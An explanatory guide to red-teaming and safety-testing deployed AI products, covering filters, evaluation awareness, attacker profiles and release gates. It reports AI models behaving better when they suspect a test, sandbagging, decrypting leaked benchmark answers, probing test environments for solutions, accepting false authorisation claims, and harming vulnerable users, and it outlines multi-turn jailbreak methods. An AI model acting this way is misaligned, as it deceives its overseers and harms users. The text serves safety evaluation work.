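Testers can learn how often a released product fails only by attacking the whole product, because separate tests of the model and its filter can underestimate it. Suppose an attacker gets forbidden advice from the bare model on 40 of 100 goals, and the filter misses 10% of a standard collection of harmful replies. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of four failures. But the attacks that beat the model may produce veiled replies, such as "another tablet won't hurt". If 36 of the 40 successes are veiled and the filter misses half of those, the product fails on about 18 goals.

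The released product may contain several models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that when Fable 5.2's filters block a request, an older model answers instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. Testers should log which model wrote each reply, or they may credit Fable with a refusal that came from Opus.

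### Reasoning on and off

One setting can matter as much as the choice of model. Cisco tested xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast twice in otherwise identical evaluations, with reasoning off and with reasoning on. With reasoning on, the share of successful multi-turn attacks was 44.83 points lower:

| Grok 4.1 Fast | Single prompts that succeeded | Multi-turn attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
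| Reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |

Chance cannot explain the multi-turn gap. Cisco held about 97 conversations per model, and even if each conversation counts as a single attempt, the gap is more than seven standard errors. However, the comparison covers only one model, and reasoning does not always help: it made the AprielGuard filter miss more risks in long inputs.

A customer may not know which settings a product uses, and a company may switch one off to save money or time. Cisco asks providers to publish how such settings affect safety, including temperature (how much chance enters the choice of words) and the strength of guardrails. Until they do, each configuration that a company ships needs its own test result or a stated reason for not having one.

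Test results can reasonably be applied to a version that differs from the tested one only by an extra filter that blocks replies, because its attack success rate should be no higher. This argument fails if the filter passes blocked requests to another model, because that model's answers need testing. Being the same model with less reasoning does not justify applying the test results, as Grok's results show.

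Each on-off setting doubles the number of configurations, so the pharmacy has 32 if it can switch reasoning, memory, file upload, web search and the refill tool on or off. It does not need to fully test all 32. Six well-chosen configurations include every on-off combination of any two settings, so testing those six would expose a problem that arises only when, say, memory and file upload are both on. These tests could still miss a problem that needs three particular settings. The configuration that most customers use should get a full test in any case.

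### Models that recognise a test

Even a test of the exact product can mislead if the model recognises it as a test. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "I think you're testing me" to a tester, and that similar remarks appeared in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment, most often in strange scenarios. Anthropic still judged the model safe, but called the remarks an urgent sign that its test scenarios needed to be more realistic.

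According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledges in its August 2026 *Risk Report* that its methods for measuring evaluation awareness are imperfect. The company lists undetected evaluation awareness among the report's limitations and adds that models may understand how it monitors them better than it thinks.

A model that suspects it is being tested can distort the results in two ways. In a propensity test, it may look safer by behaving better than it would with customers. In a capability test, it may look weaker by sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability, either because someone instructed it to or of its own accord. According to the report, a misaligned model might sandbag to improve its chances of release or to reduce the monitoring it faces. Either effect could put the model in too low a tier.

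Testers have three main ways to measure a model's awareness of being tested. One is to count how often the model mentions a test in its replies or written reasoning, which is easy, but the count depends on wording. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on an Anthropic system card, reports that Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more such comments than Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the rise mostly to more refusals and a change in how the model phrased them, not to a large change in how it reasoned about tests. The count also misses cases where a model notices a test without mentioning it. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 among its most capable models at controlling what appears in its written reasoning.

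Researchers with access to a model's internals can look there for signs that it suspects a test. Robo Rhythms' *Claude Knew It Was Being Tested 26% of the Time* (2026) describes an Anthropic tool that translates internal activity into readable text. The tool detected suspicion in 26% of problems in a coding benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real sessions. None of this suspicion appeared in the visible reasoning, so counting written remarks would have missed it.

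For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used a stricter internal measure. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means that signs of test awareness connect to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that level for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Cheema criticizes Anthropic for saying almost nothing about whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. For Opus 4.6, according to Upstox, the company did report a "moderate effect", mostly towards meeting safety expectations.

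The third way is to change whether the model believes it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment that added one line to a task designed to tempt models into cheating, saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, covers one line in one environment, and is presented as tentative.

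The pharmacy could run its conversations twice, once with a line in the standing instructions announcing a safety test. Any tester can do this, since it requires no access to the model's internals. If failures drop sharply when the test is announced, the chatbot behaves differently when it believes it is being tested, and the pharmacy should not rely on the lower failure rate. If the rate doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because the chatbot may behave the same either way or may have suspected a test both times.

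Researchers who can alter a model's internals can also make it less likely to believe it is being tested. The Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, reports that suppressing features linked to suspicion in Sonnet 4.5 cut the rate at which it voiced awareness of being tested from 80% to between 0% and 40%, while misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. Damage from the intervention itself could explain some of that rise, but we would also expect a rise if the model had been behaving better because it suspected a test.

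Sorting the transcripts by whether the pharmacy's chatbot seemed to suspect a test is a weaker check. Suppose the chatbot shows suspicion in 60 of 200 conversations, and fails in 1 of those 60 and 14 of the other 140. The overall failure rate is 7.5%, and the rate without suspicion is 10%. But the conversations that raised suspicion were probably the clumsiest attacks, which the chatbot would have refused anyway. Sorting also misses any suspicion that doesn't show in the transcript. For a post on its automated audits, Anthropic chose its main case studies from transcripts in which the model did not mention a test, but it says this alone is far from enough.

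### Longer and more realistic scenarios

The usual way to make models less aware that they are being tested is to make the tests more realistic. Kumari reports that Anthropic now starts some scenarios from real internal transcripts and supports them with realistic infrastructure. According to the Longterm Wiki, awareness was far lower in OpenAI's tests built from production data, and the realism filter in Petri 2.0, Anthropic's testing tool, cut awareness by 47.3%.

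Longer conversations can make a test more realistic, but they can also make it easier for the model to recognize. They have room for the irrelevant details, changes of subject and half-finished thoughts of real use, which testers can take from a real customer's saved history instead of inventing them. But any invented turn can reveal the test, for example if a stock list contains only round numbers or the attacker drifts from its goal. If each invented turn has a 3% chance of exposing the test, five turns expose it 14% of the time and 20 turns 46% of the time. Testers can measure this by recording the turn at which the model first shows suspicion. If suspicion rises with length, a lower failure rate in late turns may be due to the model recognizing the test rather than resisting the attack.

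Adversarial tests add a further difficulty because a model may become careful when it thinks the user is hostile. A safeguard should produce this caution, which would also protect real customers. Testers should therefore count suspicion of the user separately from suspicion of a test.

Nobody knows how much of the problem more realistic tests remove. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6. It mainly disagreed about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, because evaluation awareness may have weakened the results and the assessment had missed some minor misaligned behaviour. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts the August report's claim that awareness only partly undermines such assessments, arguing that it would undermine them far more if a model were dangerously misaligned. His reasoning is sound, since such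 a model would have the most to gain from passing.

Anthropic responds by keeping some evidence that does not depend on realistic tests, especially from monitoring models in use. Monitoring also has gaps. Mowshowitz points out that an evaluation gave models unintended internet access 141,006 times, and that Anthropic noticed this only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI.

### Simulated and real users

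Automated attackers and simulated customers make large multi-turn tests affordable, but they may not behave like people. A language model playing a worried parent tends to write complete sentences, answer every question and stay on the subject, while a real parent may misspell a medicine's name or leave for an hour and come back angry. Slang, coded terms and the right response also vary by region, according to Anthropic's guidance.

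In the Mythos 5.1 system card, doubt about whether a test result would carry over affected how Anthropic classed it. On a test of running influence campaigns, a version of the model without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. But Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the model had been persuading simulated people, who may not respond as real voters do.

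To check its simulated users, the pharmacy can mix 50 real conversations, used with permission and with names removed, with 50 simulated ones and ask staff to sort them. If staff sort about half correctly, they cannot tell the two kinds apart, and with 100 conversations, a score of up to about 60% could be luck. The new chatbot has no logs before launch, but the pharmacy may have real conversations from an older chatbot or its telephone line. It can also replay real customers' opening messages and compare the failure rate with the rate for simulated openings about the same medicines. If the two rates differ, it should trust the one from the real openings.

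### Leaked items and tests that no longer discriminate

Test questions and their answers can leak, and a model can then learn the answers in training or find them during the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a benchmark of hard web searches whose answers had spread through academic papers, blog posts and GitHub issues. In some cases, Opus 4.6 also recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers. Kumari describes a related case from OpenAI, in which models working on a cybersecurity evaluation probed the test environment for the solutions.

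If safety test questions leak into a model's training data, the model can look safer than it is, because it may have learned to refuse those particular requests. Testers can check for this by writing new questions of the same kind and comparing the results. If a chatbot fails on 2% of 200 published questions and 10% of 200 new ones, the difference is unlikely to be chance. The new questions might be harder, though, so testers should also run both sets on a model that finished training before the old set became public. If the sets are equally hard, that model should do about equally well on both. Another option is to use questions written after a model's knowledge cutoff. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the cutoff for Mythos 5.1, so the model is unlikely to have been trained on questions written that August. For agents with web access, testers need to read the search logs to check whether the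 agent found the questions online.

In its guidance, Anthropic calls a test saturated when it is so easy that the best models score almost the same. A test so hard that nearly every model fails is equally uninformative. Anthropic's influence-campaign test was also saturated, which was the other reason for calling the result inconclusive. A score near the top of a dangerous-capability test shows that the model can do nearly everything the test asks, but not how much more it can do.

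A tester can detect saturation by also testing two reference models, one known to be weak and one known to be robust. If attacks succeed 1% of the time on both models, or 98% of the time on both, the test cannot place a new model between them. If nearly every attack fails, she can allow more turns, more restarts or a stronger attacker. If nearly every attack succeeds, she can allow fewer turns or restarts, or record how many messages each successful attack took.

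### What should trigger a retest

Results also go out of date after release, sometimes without the company changing anything. The pharmacy's model supplier may update a model under the same name, and researchers may publish an attack that did not exist when the chatbot passed. The pharmacy can ask the supplier for a fixed version and for notice of changes, but for new attacks it needs a date in the calendar. Other changes call for a test aimed at whatever they could have broken:

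| Change | Retest |
|---|---|
| New model version, or a new default for reasoning | The full multi-turn test, with some new goals |
| Longer input limit | Paired tests at the new maximum and at lengths below it |
| New tool or source of documents | Conversations that try to misuse the tool, and hidden instructions in its output |
| New filter, standing instructions or fallback model | The attacks and the harmless conversations, with and without the change |
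| New attack method | That method against the product as shipped |
| New group of users, such as teenagers or another country | Simulated users checked against that group |

Filter changes deserve more suspicion than they usually get. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considers the safeguards as robust as before. The drop may consist entirely of harmless requests that the old filter blocked by mistake, but a weaker filter would also block fewer requests. Testers can't distinguish the two by counting blocks, but they can by rerunning the same attacks on both versions.

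A developer must also decide how much worse a result has to get before it counts. Cisco suggests holding a release for review if the success rate rises by more than three percentage points for any of the three most effective prompt templates or any of the three worst content types. It chose three points to exceed the largest margin of error in its single-prompt results, which was 2.11 points for a model tested on all 2,006 prompts.

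The three-point threshold is too tight for a single template or content type. The margin of error on a difference between two releases is about 1.4 times that of either result alone if the results are independent, so a margin of 2.11 points becomes almost exactly three. The margin is wider still for one template or content type, which covers only some of the prompts. In a group of 200 prompts with a true success rate of 30%, an unchanged model would appear to get worse by more than three points about a quarter of the time. With six such groups, most harmless updates would trigger a review. Using the same prompts for both versions reduces the noise, and rerunning the flagged group with more prompts will resolve many of the alarms.

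Multi-turn tests use a few hundred related attacks per model, so they need an even wider threshold or more attacks. A small regression in long conversations can go unnoticed through several updates if each version is compared only with the one before, so the pharmacy should also compare every new version with the one it first approved.

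## Matching test effort to the risk tier

A developer can always add another expert, another hundred conversations or another ten turns to a test. The pharmacy chain would run out of money long before it ran out of useful tests, and a frontier laboratory would run out of time. Someone therefore has to decide how much testing is enough for each system. EU law has a principle for judging whether a regulator has asked for too much.

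### Proportionality

The principle of proportionality requires EU authorities to fit each measure to its purpose. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., 2026) applies this principle to general-purpose AI models. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of the most advanced of these models to evaluate systemic risks. Mougan and Morlock work at the European AI Office, which would have to apply the principle, but they write in a personal capacity.

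A required test has to be suitable, necessary and balanced. It is suitable if it helps assess the risk consistently and reaches a minimum level of effectiveness. It is necessary if no less burdensome test is at least as effective, and balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit.

Effectiveness means how much the test reveals about the risk. Mougan and colleagues give four marks of an informative test:

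- Realistic: it reflects real conditions, such as noisy inputs and incomplete information. One tidy question is a poor imitation of a pharmacy customer who talks for eight turns.
- Sensitive: it detects meaningful changes in performance, which a test that every model passes or fails cannot do.
- Specific: it has a close enough tie to the risk in question. A hacking benchmark says nothing about dosing advice.
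- Rigorous: it follows measurement science, so its results are valid and reliable.

A test's burden includes the cost of developing and running it and how much it intrudes on the developer, for example by requiring access to sensitive parts of the model or interrupting a service.

Mougan and colleagues draw each test method as a curve of effectiveness against burden. Each point on the curve is one version of the test, with its own sample size and tools. The pharmacy's earlier choice of turn cap shows how this works. With 48 messages and 1,000 tokens a turn, its options were:

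| Turn cap | Conversations | Chance of finding a failure | Tokens the chatbot processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 14.9% | 96,000 |
| 4 | 12 | 38.5% | 120,000 |
| 6 | 8 | 68.2% | 168,000 |
| 8 | 6 | 64.7% | 216,000 |
| 12 | 4 | 57.5% | 312,000 |

The eight- and 12-turn versions are unnecessary because the six-turn version finds more failures with fewer tokens. If a suitable test must have at least a 50% chance of finding a failure, the three- and four-turn versions are also unsuitable. Doubling the six-turn test to 16 conversations would raise the chance to about 90% but use twice as many tokens. Whether that improvement justifies the extra tokens can't be determined from these calculations.

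### From cheap tests to demanding ones

Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with cheap tests, such as multiple-choice questions, and moving to harder ones only when the results are inconclusive, too close to the top of the scale, or worrying. Their example is a criminal using a model to find unknown flaws in open-source software, for which they compare three benchmarks. HonestCyberEval is the cheapest and shows the model which pieces of code contain planted flaws. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed on real software, but success is only a weak sign of danger. BountyBench is closer to how security experts work and takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the most flaws, tests the whole process from discovery to attack, and appears to cost the most. A regulator might require only HonestCyberEval unless warning signs appear.

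This works for capability tests because the quick test makes the task easier for the model. A quick safeguard test usually makes the attack harder, since the attacker gets one message and no chance to adapt. In Cisco's comparison, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded about nine times as often in conversation as with single prompts, so a developer that stopped after single-prompt tests would have been wrongly reassured.

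A low-effort screening test for a safeguard should give the attacker an advantage. Testers could delete refusals from the history, or prefill it with a conversation in which an older model had begun to comply. A chatbot that resists an attack under those conditions will probably also resist an ordinary customer trying the same approach.

Mougan and colleagues don't say how much a test must reveal to be suitable, or how to establish that two tests are equally effective when each is better at detecting something different. They stop their case study before choosing a benchmark because that choice requires a value judgement informed by science. However, they give considerable weight to continuing to test until there is adequate confidence in the risk estimate, in line with the EU's precautionary principle.

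They also count burden relative to a developer's size. Attackers don't care how large the developer is, so this could become a loophole. The order of the conditions limits it. A test has to be suitable before anyone weighs its burden, so a small budget can't justify a test that reveals almost nothing.

### Choosing the attacker

The minimum test effort depends on whom the safeguard has to stop. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that frameworks for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically.

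James Zhang's master's project at Tsinghua University, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), surveyed the safety policies of twelve developers and found that most describe attackers vaguely, if at all. Zhang contrasts labels such as "low-skilled" and "well-resourced" with the policy of the AI company Magic, which describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Testers can design a test around Magic's attacker, but they can't use the vague labels to decide even whether to allow five attempts or 100.

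Zhang's taxonomy describes an attacker by six attributes: technical skill with AI, knowledge of the harmful subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. Each has four or five levels. Money ranges from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and time from under a day to more than six months. At the lowest level of technical skill, people type prompts into an ordinary interface, while higher levels include people who can alter a model's weights.

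The two example profiles could both be described as "moderately capable", but they need different tests. One is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone for months with little money. The researcher already knows the subject, so testers should use expert participants and check whether the model helps with planning. The other is a criminal group of five with good technical skills, up to $1 million and less than a week. The group lacks knowledge of its target, so testers should check how well the model fills that gap over several sessions.

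Test effort should rise with the attacker's skill. Prompt-level jailbreaks may be enough when testing against a basic misuser. Testing against an expert requires systematic prompt optimisation, added tools and, where the attacker could get the weights, retraining the model. Zhang wants developers to register this mapping before the test, as medical researchers register their analysis plans, so that nobody can pick a weaker attacker after seeing the results. The taxonomy doesn't specify how many turns or restarts each attacker profile requires, and its highest levels for attackers' money are based on little data.

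Money alone is a weak limit on restarts. At $3 per million tokens, a ten-turn conversation costs about 50 cents, counting the attacker, target and judge, so an attacker in the lowest money tier could pay for 2,000 of them. Limited skill or account closures by the developer will usually stop the attacker before the money runs out.

Expert time is a better measure of how strong a safeguard is. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the time the UK AI Security Institute needed to break some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, and that its testers broke every system they tried. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that breaking the hacking safeguards on what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model took about six hours. A developer that tests for two expert hours would pass many safeguards that experts could break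 in an afternoon.

The research organisation FAR.AI measures the same thing in dollars. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and the costs differ more than a hundredfold. No universal jailbreak was found for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Zhang cites a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. For a threat of that kind, testers should continue until the estimated cost of a jailbreak reaches at least $50,000.

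### What a developer can scale

Once a developer has chosen an attacker, it can adjust seven things:

| Requirement | Reasons to raise it |
|---|---|
| Turn cap | Failures that appear late, or users who talk for hours |
| Restarts | An attacker with time, software or many accounts |
| Context lengths | File uploads, tools, memory or a longer input limit |
| Distinct items | A claim that failures are rare, or separate claims about different groups |
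| Human expert hours | Harm that only a specialist could cause or recognise |
| Access for outside testers | Harm too severe to rely on the developer's own tests |
| Frequency | Frequent changes to the model, its safeguards or its users |

These choices affect the result as well as the cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the make-up of the team, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools among the factors that can significantly change what red-teaming finds.

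Expert hours vary in value. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a weighted total for models that laboratories use internally:

$$\mathrm{CRTH}=\sum_i h_i\,\iota_i\,\alpha_i$$

Here *h* is a tester's hours, *ι* their independence from the developer and *α* their access. The access weight is 1.0 for access to the model's internals, 0.7 for permission to fine-tune it, 0.4 for an API with raised limits and 0.2 for ordinary use. A hundred hours by a fully independent team with ordinary access count as 20 weighted hours, the same as 40 hours by an in-house team with full access and an independence weight of 0.5. Mehta calls the access weights placeholders, and the total should also discount hours spent repeating what others have tried. The calculation still shows how a large number of red-teaming hours can hide poor access.

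As an example of deep access, OpenAI gave the UK institute unreleased prototypes of its biology safeguards, versions of its models with certain guardrails removed, and the reasoning of its internal monitoring models. It also switched off some protections so the testers could attack others one at a time. Time can limit testing even when access is deep. SecureBio had two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 for a week in April 2026, with the biology filters off.

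Outside testers also help because insiders come under pressure. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), 11 practitioners described red-teaming that began only after the software was built, and four described it starting just before release. One practitioner recalled a boss hinting, on the fifth day of testing, that the defending team should win to avoid trouble later. An internal tester can cite a test plan fixed in advance when resisting such pressure.

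Systems that change more often should be tested more often. In August 2026, Anthropic adjusted the biology safeguards on Fable 5, which had launched that summer. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports about 85% fewer cases in which a biology question sends the user to a less capable model. A yearly test could have missed this change for months.

### Misuse and vulnerable users

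A single tier number can't set all seven requirements, because systems can be dangerous in different ways. Mehta's other measure, for example, multiplies a model's training compute by its autonomy and its reach to estimate the damage it could do if misaligned. A companion chatbot that runs on a small model and has no tools would score close to zero, however many lonely teenagers use it. Mehta didn't design the measure to capture the harm a chatbot could do to them, but a developer who relied on it alone would hardly test the chatbot.

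Testing for misuse calls for adversarial search, since an attacker will look for the one approach that works. A distressed user isn't looking for a weakness and may never mention anything forbidden, so testers have to imitate that user over many turns.

In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) simulated people in suicidal crisis, from a teenager to an elderly person. They collected 960 conversations of 20 turns with companion apps and general assistants through the products' public interfaces. The companion apps averaged 15.1 harmful behaviours per conversation and the general assistants 5.0. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were the safest, averaging 2.1 and 1.4, but they still showed at least one harmful behaviour in nearly half of their conversations. Six experts approved the definitions in the grading scheme, but one language model applied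 them, and its error rate on these transcripts is unknown. The large gap between products is therefore more reliable than the exact counts.

*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran 1,300 scenarios on each of ten models that played companions, varying the length of the conversation. The average failure rate rose from 9.8% at one turn to 19.7% at three, 25.1% at five and 28.1% at seven. Of the seven-turn conversations that failed, 84% did so after the first reply. The simulated users had instructions to press on a particular weak spot, so these rates are better evidence of when failures appear than of how often they happen in ordinary use.

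A developer therefore needs at least two ratings, one for misuse and one for harm to users, and should base each requirement on the relevant rating.

### A plan for three systems

The following plans are illustrative, and no regulator or standards body has endorsed their numbers. The token counts cover only the system under test and assume no caching. They also assume 1,000 tokens a turn, or 300 for the companion chatbot, whose messages are short.

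The first system summarises documents of up to 100,000 tokens for a company's 200 employees and can't send messages or change files. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (Zhou, 2026) warns about insiders, curious users, and models that follow instructions hidden in the text they retrieve. An outside attacker would most likely send the company a document with a hidden instruction in it and never use the summariser directly. Most of the effort should therefore go into testing different context lengths. Testers hide 100 different instructions in documents of 4,000, 30,000 and 100,000 tokens. If none works, the failure rate for a new instruction is probably below 3%, which is tolerable for a tool that can't take actions.

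For the curious employee, the plan tests 30 forbidden goals, such as extracting someone's salary, with three five-turn conversations per goal. These conversations are short because people who want a summary rarely ask more than a few follow-up questions. Ten 20-turn conversations would reveal a severe weakness that appears in later turns, and 100 ordinary documents show whether the tool still does its job. A member of the security staff spends a day attacking it. Outside testers aren't needed unless something goes wrong. Zhou recommends regression tests, so the automated part runs again after every change.

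The second system is a public companion chatbot with half a million weekly users. Its main turn cap is 20, because Liao, Lim and colleagues found in pilots of 10 to 30 turns that most conversations had converged by about turn 15. Fifty conversations run to 100 turns to check for later failures. The plan uses 100 different simulated users in each of 12 groups, formed by dividing six age and situation groups into milder and more serious distress. Finding no failures would put the failure rate below about 3% in any one group and 0.25% overall. Restarts add little here, since a new simulated user reveals more than a second conversation with the same one.

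Simulated users can drift out of character over 100 turns. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) describes a module that checks each simulated message against the persona before sending it, and the plan uses the same check. The plan also includes 300 cheerful conversations to catch needless crisis responses, 100 saved histories of 200,000 tokens, and 100 misuse goals, each tested in five eight-turn conversations. Clinicians need about 20 minutes to read and grade a 20-turn transcript, so 120 transcripts take 40 hours. They spend another 40 hours talking to the chatbot themselves. An outside child-safety group tests the app as customers get it. The tests run again every three months and after every known change, because companion apps often change without a public version number.

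The third system is a frontier model whose release depends on its biology safeguards. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. In its card for Mythos 5, Anthropic also judged that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The plan therefore assumes two attackers, a persistent novice and a skilled team with $50,000 and a month. Neither can retrain the model because its weights are not public.

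Biosecurity specialists might be able to write 100 goals that differ in more than wording. Even if every attack on those goals failed, the model's failure rate on a new goal could still be as high as about 3%, so the plan has to put more effort into each one. For each goal, an automated attacker gets 18 conversations of ten turns and two of 40 turns. The two are longer because the longest jailbreak in the *MultiBreak* collection took 34 turns. If all 20 conversations fail, the attacker's success rate on that goal could still be as high as 14% per conversation. Testers also send 100 requests at five context lengths of up to a million tokens, with three positions at each length, and hold 1,000 conversations about legitimate biology.

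The 3/*n* rule can also give a number of expert hours. If experts break a safeguard after *m* hours on average, and the chance of a break is the same in every hour, the chance that it survives *H* hours is

$$e^{-H/m}=0.05 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; H\approx 3m$$

To rule out an average of less than 160 hours to break the safeguard, about a month of one expert's work, the testers need to attack it for 480 hours without success. Six people could do that in two weeks. Experts learn as they go, so 480 is a minimum. Judging by Davies's figures, the testers will probably break the safeguard several times, and the count has to restart after every fix. One outside team measures the model's biology skills with the filters off, and another attacks the safeguards with the kind of access that OpenAI gave the UK institute.

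| | Document summariser | Companion chatbot | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn cap | 5, with ten conversations of 20 | 20, with 50 conversations of 100; 8 for misuse | 10, with two conversations of 40 per goal |
| Restarts | 2 per goal | None for ordinary users; 4 per misuse goal | 19 per goal |
| Longest context, in tokens | 100,000 | 200,000 | 1 million |
| Distinct items | 100 hidden instructions, 30 goals | 1,200 distressed users, 100 misuse goals | 100 goals |
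| Expert hours | 8 | 80 | 480 |
| Outside testers | None | Child-safety group, using the released app | Two teams with deep access |
| Frequency | Every change, and yearly | Every change, and every three months | Every change to model or filters, with a new expert campaign every six months |
| Messages | 1,050 | 39,100 | 37,500 |
| Tokens | 39 million | 196 million | 703 million |

The companion chatbot needs slightly more messages than the frontier model, although most people would put it in a lower tier. The frontier model needs six times as many expert hours and much deeper outside access. Its most expensive automated test has a million tokens of context and uses 300 million tokens for 300 replies. A developer short of money could test that length at one position instead of three.

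### Fixed turn caps

Any number in such a plan can go out of date, which is why Anthropic dropped its fixed figures for elicitation in 2024. A published cap on conversation length also invites gaming, since a developer can train its model on conversations of up to 20 turns without learning how it behaves at turn 25.

Testers usually extend the turn cap until the failure curve flattens. They continue every conversation that hasn't yet failed, say five turns at a time, and stop when a block of turns produces almost no new failures, so the cap adjusts to each model.

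In the companion results, GPT-5.6 Luna's failure rate rose only from 5.1% to 5.4% between five and seven turns, while Qwen3-32B's rose from 51.3% to 57.9%. A tester could stop with Luna but would have to continue with Qwen. Even with 1,300 conversations at each length, the margin of error on Luna's increase is about 1.7 points, so the curve is flat only to that precision. With 100 conversations, almost any gentle rise would look flat, so the rule needs a minimum sample. If 150 conversations enter a block and none fails, the true failure rate for that block is probably below 2%.

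A curve can also keep falling slowly for many turns. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested small open models against an attacker that never gave up. On one request, the share of safe replies from GPT-OSS-20B dropped from 90% at the first reply to 46% at the sixth and 28% at the 51st. The share fell about nine points a turn at first but only 0.4 points a turn later, so a tester looking at five turns at a time could easily mistake the later decline for a flat curve.

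These figures don't show that conversations kept failing for the first time after turn six. Salmani and Lewis continued each conversation after its first unsafe reply, so some of the later decline may come from models that had already replied unsafely and then did so more often. They also used only two harmful requests, one automated judge, and the same model as both target and attacker. Their work supports including some very long conversations, but it is a poor basis for choosing a cap on length.

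The rule handles outdated numbers fairly well, as long as the plan keeps some long conversations to catch failures that begin after a flat stretch. It is less effective at preventing gaming, because a developer can flatten the curve by using an attacker that loses track of its goal after ten turns. Requiring the same attacker to find late failures in a model known to have them would prevent most of this. The rule can also take much more compute, since going from 20 turns to 40 nearly quadruples the tokens per conversation.

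### Small developers

The other common objection is that heavy testing favours large companies. If tokens cost $3 per million and the attacker and judge each use as many as the target, computing costs about $350, $1,800 and $6,300 for the three plans. At $100 an hour, the experts cost $800, $8,000 and $48,000. Experts are the larger expense in all three plans, so cheaper models alone will not make testing affordable.

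Shared tools reduce the work. The data and code for both companion studies are public, and Zhang and colleagues released CART, their adaptive testing system, which keeps complete records so that others can check each finding. A small company can start from these instead of writing its own simulated users. But public scenarios can leak into training data, and shared tools don't cover the pharmacy's rule about printed labels. The pharmacist still has to define the failures and check a sample of the judge's verdicts.

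Commercial red-teaming services have similar limits. *GreyZone* (2026) follows them through whole attacks on AI agents. In one case, an agent refused a request but then accepted a claim that the request had been authorised, and confidential notes left the boundary meant to contain them. A buyer who looked only at the first refusal would have recorded a pass. The case studies don't show which service is best, so a small company should at least ask for full records and check that any attack reported as successful meets the company's own definition of harm.

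Escalating only on warning signs saves more money, but it depends on the cheap test detecting them. If a chatbot fails in 2% of conversations, a screening test of 60 conversations has a 30% chance of finding no failures, and a test of 150 has a 5% chance. The extra 90 conversations cost little compared with a day of expert work, so the first stage is a poor place to save money. Complaints, new tools and a growing number of users should also trigger the next stage.

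Mehta would tie requirements to capability and footprint, and would spare small and open-source projects heavy compliance. That is reasonable for a small team with few users, but a small company can have a large footprint. The companion app Replika has about 542,000 monthly users. A company of ten people with that many users should get help with the cost of its tests, from shared tools or its model supplier, but its tests should be as long as a large company's.

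## What evidence should support a release

Testing a system according to its risk tier produces failure counts, and someone must decide, often days before the planned launch, whether they are low enough to release it. That decision depends on a claim about how much risk is acceptable, a release gate, the test results, and the reasons to trust those results.

### Writing the gate before the test

The pharmacy might claim that its chatbot gives forbidden dosing advice in fewer than 2% of ordinary conversations, and that an attacker with 50 messages can get such advice about fewer than 10% of medicines. Those limits are judgements about harm that testers can't derive from data, so a pharmacist and the chain's management should set them.

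The release gate should require the upper end of the one-sided 95% confidence interval for the failure rate to be below 2%. A measured rate below 2% is not enough, because a small sample can fall below the limit by luck. Zero failures in 149 conversations would meet this standard, and so would ten in 850. With either sample size, a chatbot that actually fails in 2% of conversations has at most a 5% chance of passing.

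However, a chatbot that fails in only 1% of conversations, half the limit, would pass the small test 22% of the time and the large one 76% of the time. A strict gate on a small test therefore holds back many acceptable products, and after a few delays the team will want to loosen the gate. The larger test costs little compared with these delays. At $3 per million tokens, 850 eight-turn conversations cost about $275, including the simulated customer and the judge.

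For the attack test, the pharmacy could try 100 medicines, and four successes at most would support its 10% limit. The whole gate might look like this:

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| At most 10 failures in 850 ordinary conversations, at most 4 medicines out of 100 under attack, and needless refusals in at most 5% of harmless conversations | Release |
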